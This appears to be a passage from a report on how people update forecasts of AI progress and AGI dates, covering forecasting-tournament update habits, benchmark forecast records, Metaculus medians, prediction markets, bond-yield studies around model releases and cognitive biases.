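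Suppose one of them is asked whether Bashar al-Assad will lose the presidency of Syria by a certain date. She says 25%, later enters 25% again, rises to 45% and finally drops to 9%. Atanasov and colleagues described such a record with three numbers:

- Frequency is the number of forecasts, leaving out repeats. Hers is 3, and the average was 2.0 per question.
- Magnitude is the average size of a change. Hers is 28 percentage points, from changes of 20 and 36, and the average was 20.
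- Confirmation is the share of forecasts that repeat the previous one. Hers is 25%, and the average was 19%.

They measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that doubles the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. To avoid finding a link by chance, they measured people's habits on a random half of their questions and used those habits to predict accuracy on the other half. The table gives the predicted score for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. An untrained forecaster who is average on all three has a predicted score of 0.36.

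| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of an update | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of repeated forecasts | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often but by small amounts. So did the "superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, who made 5.1 forecasts per question after their promotion, with an average change of 11 points.

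### Why small steps can mark skill without causing it

A forecaster who starts near the right answer needs to revise little. Suppose two people both end at 5% on the question about Assad. One began at 15%, because presidents rarely fall in any given three months, and the other began at 50%. The second person started too high and was right to move 45 points, because moving only 10, as the first did, would have left them at 40%.

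The tournament data fit this explanation. People who made small updates had much more accurate first forecasts, but their advantage was only about a third as large on their last forecasts. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones.

Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. The forecaster in the Assad example would go from 25% to 39% and then to about 14% with updates 30% smaller, or from 25% to 51% and then to about 4% with updates 30% larger. Shrinking everyone's updates made the last forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made them 0.3% better. About 65% of people would have been more accurate with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. This is evidence of underreaction, but the loss of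 accuracy was tiny compared with the difference between forecasters in the same analysis, where people who made small updates had an average score of 0.22 and people who made large ones had 0.29.

The tournament's organisers also randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training, which taught them to start from base rates, combine several sources and revise their forecasts in response to news. The training improved accuracy by 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters' updates were 12% smaller and seemed to be about 15% more frequent, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance.

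Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates accounted for 29% of the training's benefit, with an interval from 9% to 55%. The training was randomly assigned, so the results show that it reduced update size and improved accuracy. They don't show that the smaller updates caused the improvement, because update size was not randomly assigned. The lesson on base rates may have given people better first forecasts, which needed less correction. Atanasov and colleagues warn against advising forecasters to make smaller updates.

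The link between small updates and accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In 73% of cases, timing was relevant and the event did not happen. A forecaster can do well on such questions by starting with a low probability and gradually lowering it. On the other questions, the link was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, although only 165 people had answered enough of them. A question about AGI by 2030 will belong to the first group if AGI doesn't arrive by then, but nobody can know that in advance.

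### Too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test, which compares belief movement with the fall in uncertainty, to 593,218 forecasts made between 2011 and 2014 by 3,408 people about 291 events. They found the 20% excess movement mentioned earlier, and the excess was positive for 64% of forecasters. Each person's excess was also fairly stable. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between their excess in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. Random errors in the stated numbers could explain the whole excess only if they had a standard deviation of 13 points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin found implausible.

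When Atanasov and colleagues ran the same test, most of the excess came from people who made large updates, while those who made small updates were close to the Bayesian standard. Both analyses used forecasts from the same project, so this is not independent confirmation.

The excess movement is compatible with the simulation, in which slightly larger updates would have helped, and with the many laboratory experiments in which people moved too little, because the movement test also picks up bad starting points. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to events that happen 30% of the time, and ignores all news until the outcome. The forecaster's probability then jumps to 100% in 30% of cases and falls to zero in the rest. Average movement is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, almost three times the initial uncertainty of 0.09, so the forecaster moved too much by the test's standard without reacting to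 any news before the outcome.

That can't be the main explanation, because the excess rose to 32% when Augenblick and Rabin left out the final outcomes. A better candidate is base-rate neglect, whose effect was mild in the card experiment that varied the priors but accumulates over many updates. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation of 20 successive signals, giving the prior 95% of its proper weight at each update produced 14% too much movement, and giving it 85% produced 66% too much. Giving each new signal 85% of its proper weight produced 16% too little movement. A forecaster could therefore give each piece of news too little weight and still move too much over a whole question.

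Overreacting to weak signals, as people did in the card experiments, would have a similar effect, since a geopolitical question attracts a lot of minor news. The tournament data can't separate these causes because nobody knows how strong each day's news was.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

The best-documented short-term AI forecasts come from a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the year-end values of several benchmarks and other indicators. Epoch AI compared the predictions with the results. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, so some benchmarks have two starting scores.

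| Benchmark | Best score at the time | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

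The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the models gained 47. Judging by the reasons they gave, some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The RE-Bench result may understate progress, because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems and Epoch AI thought newer models might have done better. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July.

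Forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which the more optimistic forecasters tripled. Tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

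Some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges for the benchmarks contained it, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

These people were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their good results on benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well more sceptical groups would do.

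### A record of low forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, asked superforecasters and subject experts for forecasts between June and October 2022. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 short-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By mid-2025, language models had scored much higher than either group expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

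Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, but later ones were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute had published the forecasts. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

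The miss was real but smaller than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note under the institute's post, four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Much of the apparent jump came from a single model solving problems that different earlier models had already solved.

The panel made a similar forecast in spring 2026. METR's longest time horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply one doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. METR's horizon at 50% success had been doubling every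 four months. The medians may come from different people, but anyone who holds both views should be able to explain why they expect progress to slow so sharply.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports another forecast that events may have overtaken. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the proof that Mowshowitz credited to Claude and Levent Alpoge stands, this happened more than thirteen years before the deadline. That wouldn't make the 60% forecast wrong, although spread evenly over fifteen years it comes to only 4% a year.

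Company leaders are the main exception to this pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the results most. AI experts underestimated them by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Todd also included his own projections from March 2025, which were too slow.

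### The panel's dates for AGI

The panel gives much later dates for AGI than most of the forecasters in the earlier sections. In its April and May questions, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that could beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

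The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 estimate assumes that the event will happen eventually, so the date for an overall 50% chance is later. An 80% chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

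The question is also about when panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, which could be years after it does. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and a decade of argument about whether it counts should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute earlier revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it had presented a similar question, about the panel's future opinions.

The institute gives no earlier AGI date to compare with these, but it repeated a question from mid-2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In about nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

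Some individuals changed their answers more than these averages show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

### Forecasting too low and moving too far

Forecasters' recorded errors on AI benchmarks are mostly underestimates of progress, while individuals forecasting geopolitical questions changed their estimates too much. One person could make both errors, expecting too little progress all year but still raising a forecast from 20% to 35% after each launch and drifting back before the next. A survey that collects only one forecast per question would show the underestimation but not the swings.

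The AI Digest survey allows one comparison of forecasts made before and after a release. Epoch AI found that before o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result, and after o3, it was about 10% above. Epoch AI considers this a slight overreaction, but the change still removed two thirds of the error. Some of the overshoot may not reflect forecasters' judgment, because they saw OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which gave o3 at most 18.7%.

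The panel's repeated question allows a rougher check. The published averages suggest that the experts' combined distribution has a variance of about 1.3 squared levels. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to uncertainty within individuals, which would leave about 0.65 for a typical person. The expected squared movement in that person's forecast by the time the answer is clear is the same amount. Since 26% of people moved by more than one level, the average squared movement was at least 0.26, or 40% of the expected total, in the first nine months of about fifteen years. This looks like too much, but careless answers could explain it. Random variation in each answer with a standard deviation of just over a third of a level would produce 0.26 on its own.

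A forecaster whose benchmark predictions keep turning out too low should raise the next one immediately, because errors that are always in the same direction are predictable. Misses on related benchmarks are somewhat weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all rose with the same few generations of language models, so three low forecasts from 2022 may amount to little more than one mistake.

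The record's implications for AGI dates are less clear. The geopolitical questions closed within months and the benchmark questions within a few years, so forecasters could check their accuracy, but nobody has yet been scored on an AGI date. Epoch AI found no sign in the 2025 survey that skill at predicting benchmarks shows whose AGI dates to trust. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

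## Forecasting platforms and markets after major releases

Groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute survey people about AGI a few times a year at most. On Metaculus, forecasters can change their dates at any time, so its record includes the days just before and after a launch. Betting and bond prices also change daily, although bond prices reflect much besides AI.

### How Metaculus forms a community forecast

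Each forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus takes a weighted average of everyone's latest distributions and publishes its median. It numbers these entries from oldest to newest and gives entry i a weight proportional to e^√i, so newer entries count more. On a question with n forecasters, about √n new entries are enough to change the forecast substantially.

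In spring 2022, an AGI question on the platform had 298 forecasters, so about 18 new entries could move it. By the formula, the newest 18 entries out of 298 carry 43% of the weight. Suppose the other 280 forecasters together give AGI a 42% chance of arriving by 2039, and 18 newcomers give it 60%:

0.57 × 42% + 0.43 × 60% ≈ 50%

The published median is now 2039. It could have been 2043 a week earlier, although none of the 280 changed their mind.

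The median on that question moved from 2043 to 2039 in about a week, when the question received almost 18 predictions. The change might reflect new forecasters, earlier forecasters who revised their dates, or both. The median on a large question is nearly as easy to move, because even with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 44 entries carry about 41% of the weight.

### Two definitions of AGI

Metaculus opened both of its main AGI questions in 2020. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), asks for a single system that can do all of the following:

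- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation
- score 90% on questions that need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school-leaving test, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

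The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. Both questions require the system to be unified enough to explain what it is doing.

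### The medians since 2020

The figures up to spring 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the later ones come from Metaculus's own pages. Two readings are undated, but they are from before 21 December 2024, because the number of forecasters rises over time and was lower in both readings than on that date.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
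|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Before 21 December 2024 | November 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Slightly later, before 21 December 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 21 December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| About February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
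| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| After 20 June 2026, exact date uncertain | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

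The largest change came between spring 2022 and spring 2023, when the median for general AI moved almost 26 years earlier and the median for weakly general AI moved almost 17 years earlier. PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato came out early in that period, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out towards the end. The change lasted, with every later median for general AI in the table falling between 2030 and 2033.

New participants could account for much of the change in the median. The question about weakly general AI had about 20 forecasters at first and 747 by spring 2023. Its median a year earlier suggests that it was the question with 298 forecasters at that time. If so, and if none of those 298 had returned to update their forecasts, the newcomers would have had more than 99.99% of the weight. The two medians alone therefore don't show that any individual changed their mind.

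Other evidence suggests that many people did. Cotra and Lifland both moved their medians about ten years earlier in mid-2022. On Metaculus, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose steeply from January to June 2022 and again after ChatGPT, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). By autumn 2023 it was consistently above 95%. New participants could have affected this question too, but because Cotra and Lifland moved in the same direction, real news is the most likely main cause.

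### A jump that reversed

The forecast for general AI moved from July 2032 to April 2030 by about February 2025, but was back at July 2032 on 9 August. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini followed in January. Developers then released several more models, including GPT-5 on 7 August.

The swing was modest in terms of probability, although a move of more than two years in each direction looks like an overreaction. If probability built up evenly between the quartiles that Metaculus published in August, forecasters that month gave general AI about a 38% chance of arriving by April 2030, down from 50% in February. If the earlier distribution with a July 2032 median had the same shape as the August one, the jump and its reversal added about 0.03 of belief movement (the sum of squared changes in probability), an eighth of what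 a coherent forecaster starting at 38% should expect before the question resolves.

The reversal could also have been a reasonable response to several months without a large jump, as Greenblatt's cut that August may have been.

The forecast for weakly general AI hardly moved after GPT-5's release. The median was 2 May 2027 on 18 July, three weeks before the release, and 19 April 2027 on 31 August, three weeks after it. Both quartiles moved slightly later. Only 11 new forecasters joined in that time, although existing ones could also have updated. By 30 October the median was six months later than in August. Anyone who compared only July and October might attribute to GPT-5 a shift that happened after the August reading.

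The effect of o3 is harder to isolate. On 21 December 2024, the day after o3 was announced, the median forecast date for weakly general AI was about ten months earlier than in the previous reading. The previous reading has no exact date, so some or all of the change may have come before the announcement.

### Later dates during rapid progress

In the 19 months from December 2024 to July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 20 months later. In every dated reading, it was roughly 20 to 25 months away. Forecasters can produce this pattern without hearing any news, like the one in the earlier example whose median moved back a year every year. The later dates are therefore not evidence that forecasters thought AI was slowing down, but they do suggest that releases such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview did not, on balance, make this milestone seem closer.

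The criteria are one possible explanation. Current models can easily do SAT mathematics, but they have almost certainly been trained on more than ten SAT exams. Developers have little commercial reason to train a model on fewer, or to test a chatbot on Montezuma's Revenge. A forecaster who had been thinking of AGI in general, and then read the conditions closely, would move to a later date without any bad news about AI. Forecasters can also move to earlier dates if they come to expect Metaculus to apply the conditions loosely.

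The median for the harder question, by contrast, went from 7.6 years away in October 2025 to 6.2 years away in July 2026. In the latest reading, both medians moved earlier, to September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. By the same method as above, June's quartiles imply that forecasters then gave general AI a 35% chance of arriving by November 2030. Raising that to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

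Its comment count shows that this reading came after the one from June, but not whether it came before or after GPT-6 Astra's launch in September. There is no later reading to show whether the change lasted.

### Why timing does not show cause

Major releases are now so frequent that a jump will often follow one by coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi list 16 release dates in 2025 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. About 169 days of that year (46%) fell on a release date or within two weeks after one. Including the Meta and DeepSeek releases, which they list separately, raises the share to 56%. A jump unrelated to any release would therefore have had about an even chance of falling in one of these periods.

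The direction of the changes doesn't show much either. Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast for general AI 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. Across 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, the median moved earlier 17 times and later 13 times. Thirty coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

This comparison slightly understates the effect of the releases, because a median tends to move later as time passes without AGI. Some releases were also disappointing and should have moved it later. But if most major models had been large positive surprises, the split should have been more uneven.

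News can also come out before the launch. OpenAI may announce a model months before its public release, and outside testers often try a model early. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, mentions a prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release, which began to rise on 3 August, four days before the launch. A forecaster who compares only the day before the launch with the day after could miss part of the reaction.

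### Betting on AGI dates

The available prediction market prices are weak evidence about AGI dates, although markets should discourage careless forecasts by paying traders who are right. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of roughly 40% when it trades at 40 cents.

Manifold, where people mostly bet with play money, has a copy of the Metaculus question about general AI, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its expected date was about January 2036 in April 2025 and about May 2036 a year later. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in between. The market had 23 traders on both dates, and its price changes only when someone trades, so the small shift may reflect a lack of trading rather than a judgment that neither model was important. The expected dates are also means rather than medians, so they are not directly comparable with Metaculus's.

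Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had 268 traders and stood at 29% in March 2025. In July, Metaculus's forecasters gave their version a 25% chance by almost the same deadline. Unlike Metaculus's version, the Manifold market required industry experts to agree that weak AGI had arrived. One trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Another bet against it because of its video game and unified-system requirements. The 29% therefore reflected opinions about both AI and how the market's creator would judge the result.

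Betting real money, as on Kalshi and Polymarket, gives people a stronger reason to correct a bad price, but less so when the deadline is distant. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives within four years costs 40 cents, and the platform pays no interest on money tied up in bets. Safe bonds paying 4% a year would turn 40 cents into 47 over that time, so buying the contract makes sense only for someone who gives AGI more than a 47% chance. Betting against it costs 60 cents, which bonds would turn into 70, so that bet makes sense only for someone who gives AGI less than a 30% chance. The price could therefore stay at 40 cents while everyone's estimate was anywhere from 30% to 47%. Most single releases would not justify moving an estimate across that whole range, and fees and the risk of a disputed result widen it further.

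A winning bet on AGI may also be worth less to the trader, because AGI could have made them rich enough that the money matters less, or killed them. Traders who see a 40% chance of AGI might therefore pay less than 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it arrives.

Contracts that settle within weeks, such as bets on which company will have the top-rated model at the end of the month, avoid most of these problems and attract traders who know the field. But they measure how companies rank against each other. If OpenAI launches a weaker model than traders expected, the price of its contract falls and a competitor's rises, even if both companies' models are improving quickly. Similarly, betting on the release week of GPT-5 provided information about OpenAI's schedule but not about when AGI would arrive.

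### Why AI should affect interest rates

Andrews and Farboodi measured changes in the yields of US government bonds, a market with far more money in it. A yield is the annual return investors get by buying a bond at its current price and holding it until it matures, so it falls when the bond's price rises.

People save partly because they expect to need the money more later. If they think AI will make them much richer, or fear it will kill everyone, they have less reason to save, and borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade them. Either belief should therefore raise interest rates, while greater uncertainty about future income could lower rates by making people save as a precaution.

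In a simple version of the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, long-term real interest rates rise by two percentage points when expected annual growth rises by one point. They rise by one point when the annual probability of a catastrophe, or of abundance so great that money stops mattering, rises by one point.

### What happened to bond yields

The original version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found the opposite of what growing belief in transformative AI should produce. According to MIT Sloan, it covered 15 release dates from five companies. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi wrote that the yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds typically fell by more than ten basis points, or 0.1 percentage points. (MIT Sloan's article mistakenly says that bond prices fell.)

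Andrews and Farboodi's July 2026 version covers the 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, using ordinary government bonds with maturities of 1 to 30 years and inflation-protected ones with maturities of 2 to 20. They measured yield changes from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after it, and from 30 before to 30 after. Average yields still fell, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and remained lower six weeks after the release. The falls usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which could reflect early access or leaks.

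They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see whether chance could explain this. They also shifted the bond data forwards and backwards relative to the real release dates. The table gives the probability of results at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Method | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
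|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All 30 | Shifted data | 8% | 15% |
| 17 with an earlier Metaculus median | Random dates | 0.7% | 4% |
| 17 with an earlier Metaculus median | Shifted data | 3% | 12% |

Bond yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily be due to chance. The result did not depend on any single release, but leaving out certain pairs or groups of three made it statistically insignificant. That matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude, for example, both came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which also affected yields. Share prices of Nvidia and large US companies showed no clear pattern.

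The wider period leaves no ordinary days in 2025 for comparison, because every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of one of the 16 releases. The regression can separate the effects of overlapping releases only by assuming that all releases affect yields in the same way and that their effects add up.

### Rival explanations

Under the simple model, the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these declines add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. Investors would therefore have needed to believe at the start that an extreme outcome had at least a 2.9% chance of happening each year, unless other news had raised the probability between releases. Andrews and Farboodi think the size of these estimates is a good reason to consider other explanations.

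Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The 2026 version of the study leans toward yes. It argues that releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, so investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, but that the fall in yields doesn't show what they expect transformative AI to do.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss two ways in which good news about AI could lower yields without lowering expected growth. AI might shift wealth towards shareholders, leaving the people who buy safe bonds worse off and more eager to save. Or it might make wealthy people richer, and because they save a larger share of their income, demand for bonds would rise.

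Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer another explanation. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, make US government debt safer and let the government borrow more cheaply. They calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth could lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in. A fall of 10 basis points would require only a tiny increase in expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi point out that, if this explanation is right, the cost of insuring against a US government default should also have fallen, but they found no strong pattern in that cost.

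Björkegren criticized the original study's choice of releases, which were mostly of closed models, whose developers keep the trained weights private. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open. Over the 15 trading days on each side of a release, long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points for the median closed model and rose by roughly ten for the median open one. Across both types, the change was close to zero.

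Metaculus's AGI forecasts had moved similarly around open and closed releases, so a change in expected AGI dates can't easily explain opposite movements in yields. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that came with earlier Metaculus medians and those that came with later ones, though that difference was the main pattern in the 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their list, yields still fell around the releases with earlier medians, but the evidence was weaker. The effect may be real for closed models, perhaps because investors expect open and closed AI to benefit different companies, but a result that depends this much on which releases are included is poor evidence about timelines.

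The study also does not test for overreaction. Yields that stay lower for six weeks are some evidence against an immediate reversal, but nobody knows how far they should have fallen.

### A test for overreaction

The best data for such a test would be probabilities that the same people repeatedly assign to fixed deadlines, such as AGI by 2030 and by 2035. Full distributions would provide these probabilities, but median dates alone can't reveal an overreaction. Researchers would choose the releases and the length of the periods before looking at the forecasts.

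They could then measure how much each person's probability changed around a release and how much it changed over, say, the following three months:

later change = a + b × first change

For a coherent forecaster, b is zero, because the first change shouldn't help predict the next one. If people overreact and then correct themselves, b is negative. A value of −0.5, for example, would mean a 10-point rise is typically followed by a 5-point fall. If people underreact and catch up slowly, b is positive. Running the same calculation for periods without major releases would show whether the pattern is specific to releases.

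Individual forecasts matter here because Metaculus's weighting alone can make the combined forecast reverse. In the example with 18 newcomers, the chance of AGI by 2039 rose from 42% to 50%. If the 280 earlier forecasters later return and confirm their old estimates, they regain most of the weight and the combined forecast falls back towards 42%. A researcher who looked only at the combined forecast would see an overreaction, even though nobody had changed their mind. Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus to respond to news more slowly than financial markets do, which could create the opposite pattern, an apparent underreaction.

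The test would also need many releases. If the first and later changes vary by about the same amount, 30 independent releases would give b a standard error of about 0.18, so only a typical reversal of more than about a third would be distinguishable from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a 30% reversal would require almost 90 releases. Releases are now so close together that the months after one often include the next, which makes the effective number smaller. More forecasters would help less than more releases, because everyone reacts to the same news.

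Nobody seems to have run this test on AGI forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* tested AI questions for excess movement but did not examine what happened after particular releases. Andrews and Farboodi used comparison dates and followed yields for weeks, but they used Metaculus medians only to sort releases into good and bad news.

Metaculus's published medians include one clear reversal, in 2025, and one very large, lasting change, in 2022 and 2023. The lasting change suggests that forecasters had been too slow to update, while the reversal might have been an overreaction or a sensible response to a disappointing half-year. Metaculus keeps a dated history of each forecaster's entries, so it could run the test on people who forecast both before and after a release.

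## First-hand encounters with AI systems

Metaculus records when a forecaster changed a date, but not why. People who follow AI often explain their own changes, commonly by saying that they tried a new system and found it better than they had imagined. Using a system provides evidence about it, but it also leaves vivid, recent and personal memories, and psychologists have found that people give such memories extra weight.

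### Availability, recency and personal experience

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had people listen to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether a list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

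Recency is the extra influence of whatever came last. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion*, Miller and Campbell (1959) presented students with an edited trial that put the plaintiff's case in one block and the defendant's in another. Students who heard the blocks a week apart and gave their opinion straight after the second leaned towards the side they had just heard. They leaned towards the first side when the second block immediately followed the first and they gave their opinion a week later. A forecaster who hears the case for long timelines in October, tries an impressive agent in December and revises their AGI date that evening is in the same situation as the students who heard the blocks a week apart and answered immediately.

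People also give too much weight to individual accounts and to their own experience. Borgida and Nisbett (1977) found that psychology students choosing courses relied much more on a few students' in-person comments than on average ratings. Simonsohn and colleagues (2008) found that people playing games in which they saw everyone's results reacted more strongly to players they had faced than to those they had only watched.

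Personal experience is usually a small sample, too. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) let people learn about gambles by drawing outcomes from them instead of reading the odds. People chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, partly because they had drawn so few samples. Similarly, someone who gives a new agent seven jobs has a 48% chance of seeing no failures even if the agent fails one time in ten.

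None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest that forecasters will give a week of using a new model too much weight relative to years of benchmark results.

### Carlsmith's surprise

Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that he had known about scaling laws, had no theory of why progress would stop, and had expected language models to improve quickly. Yet part of him, which he called his gut, was surprised when he first used one of that year's new models.

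Carlsmith also describes agreeing with a friend that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations. Months later, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. As he read it, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. But a year earlier he would have thought an experiment like that very likely, so the paper should hardly have changed his mind.

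He calls the skill of catching such reactions "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he credits to Trevor Levin. Ordinary surprise suggests an error in a person's explicit beliefs, but in these cases the beliefs were right and the surprise came from not taking them seriously enough.

Carlsmith's remedy is to imagine the expected system before it arrives. Suppose someone gives GPT-6 an 80% chance of being "scary smart". Before encountering it, they put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for an overall estimate of 18%. If they would raise the 20% to 50% on encountering such a system, and they trust that reaction, their overall estimate today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%).

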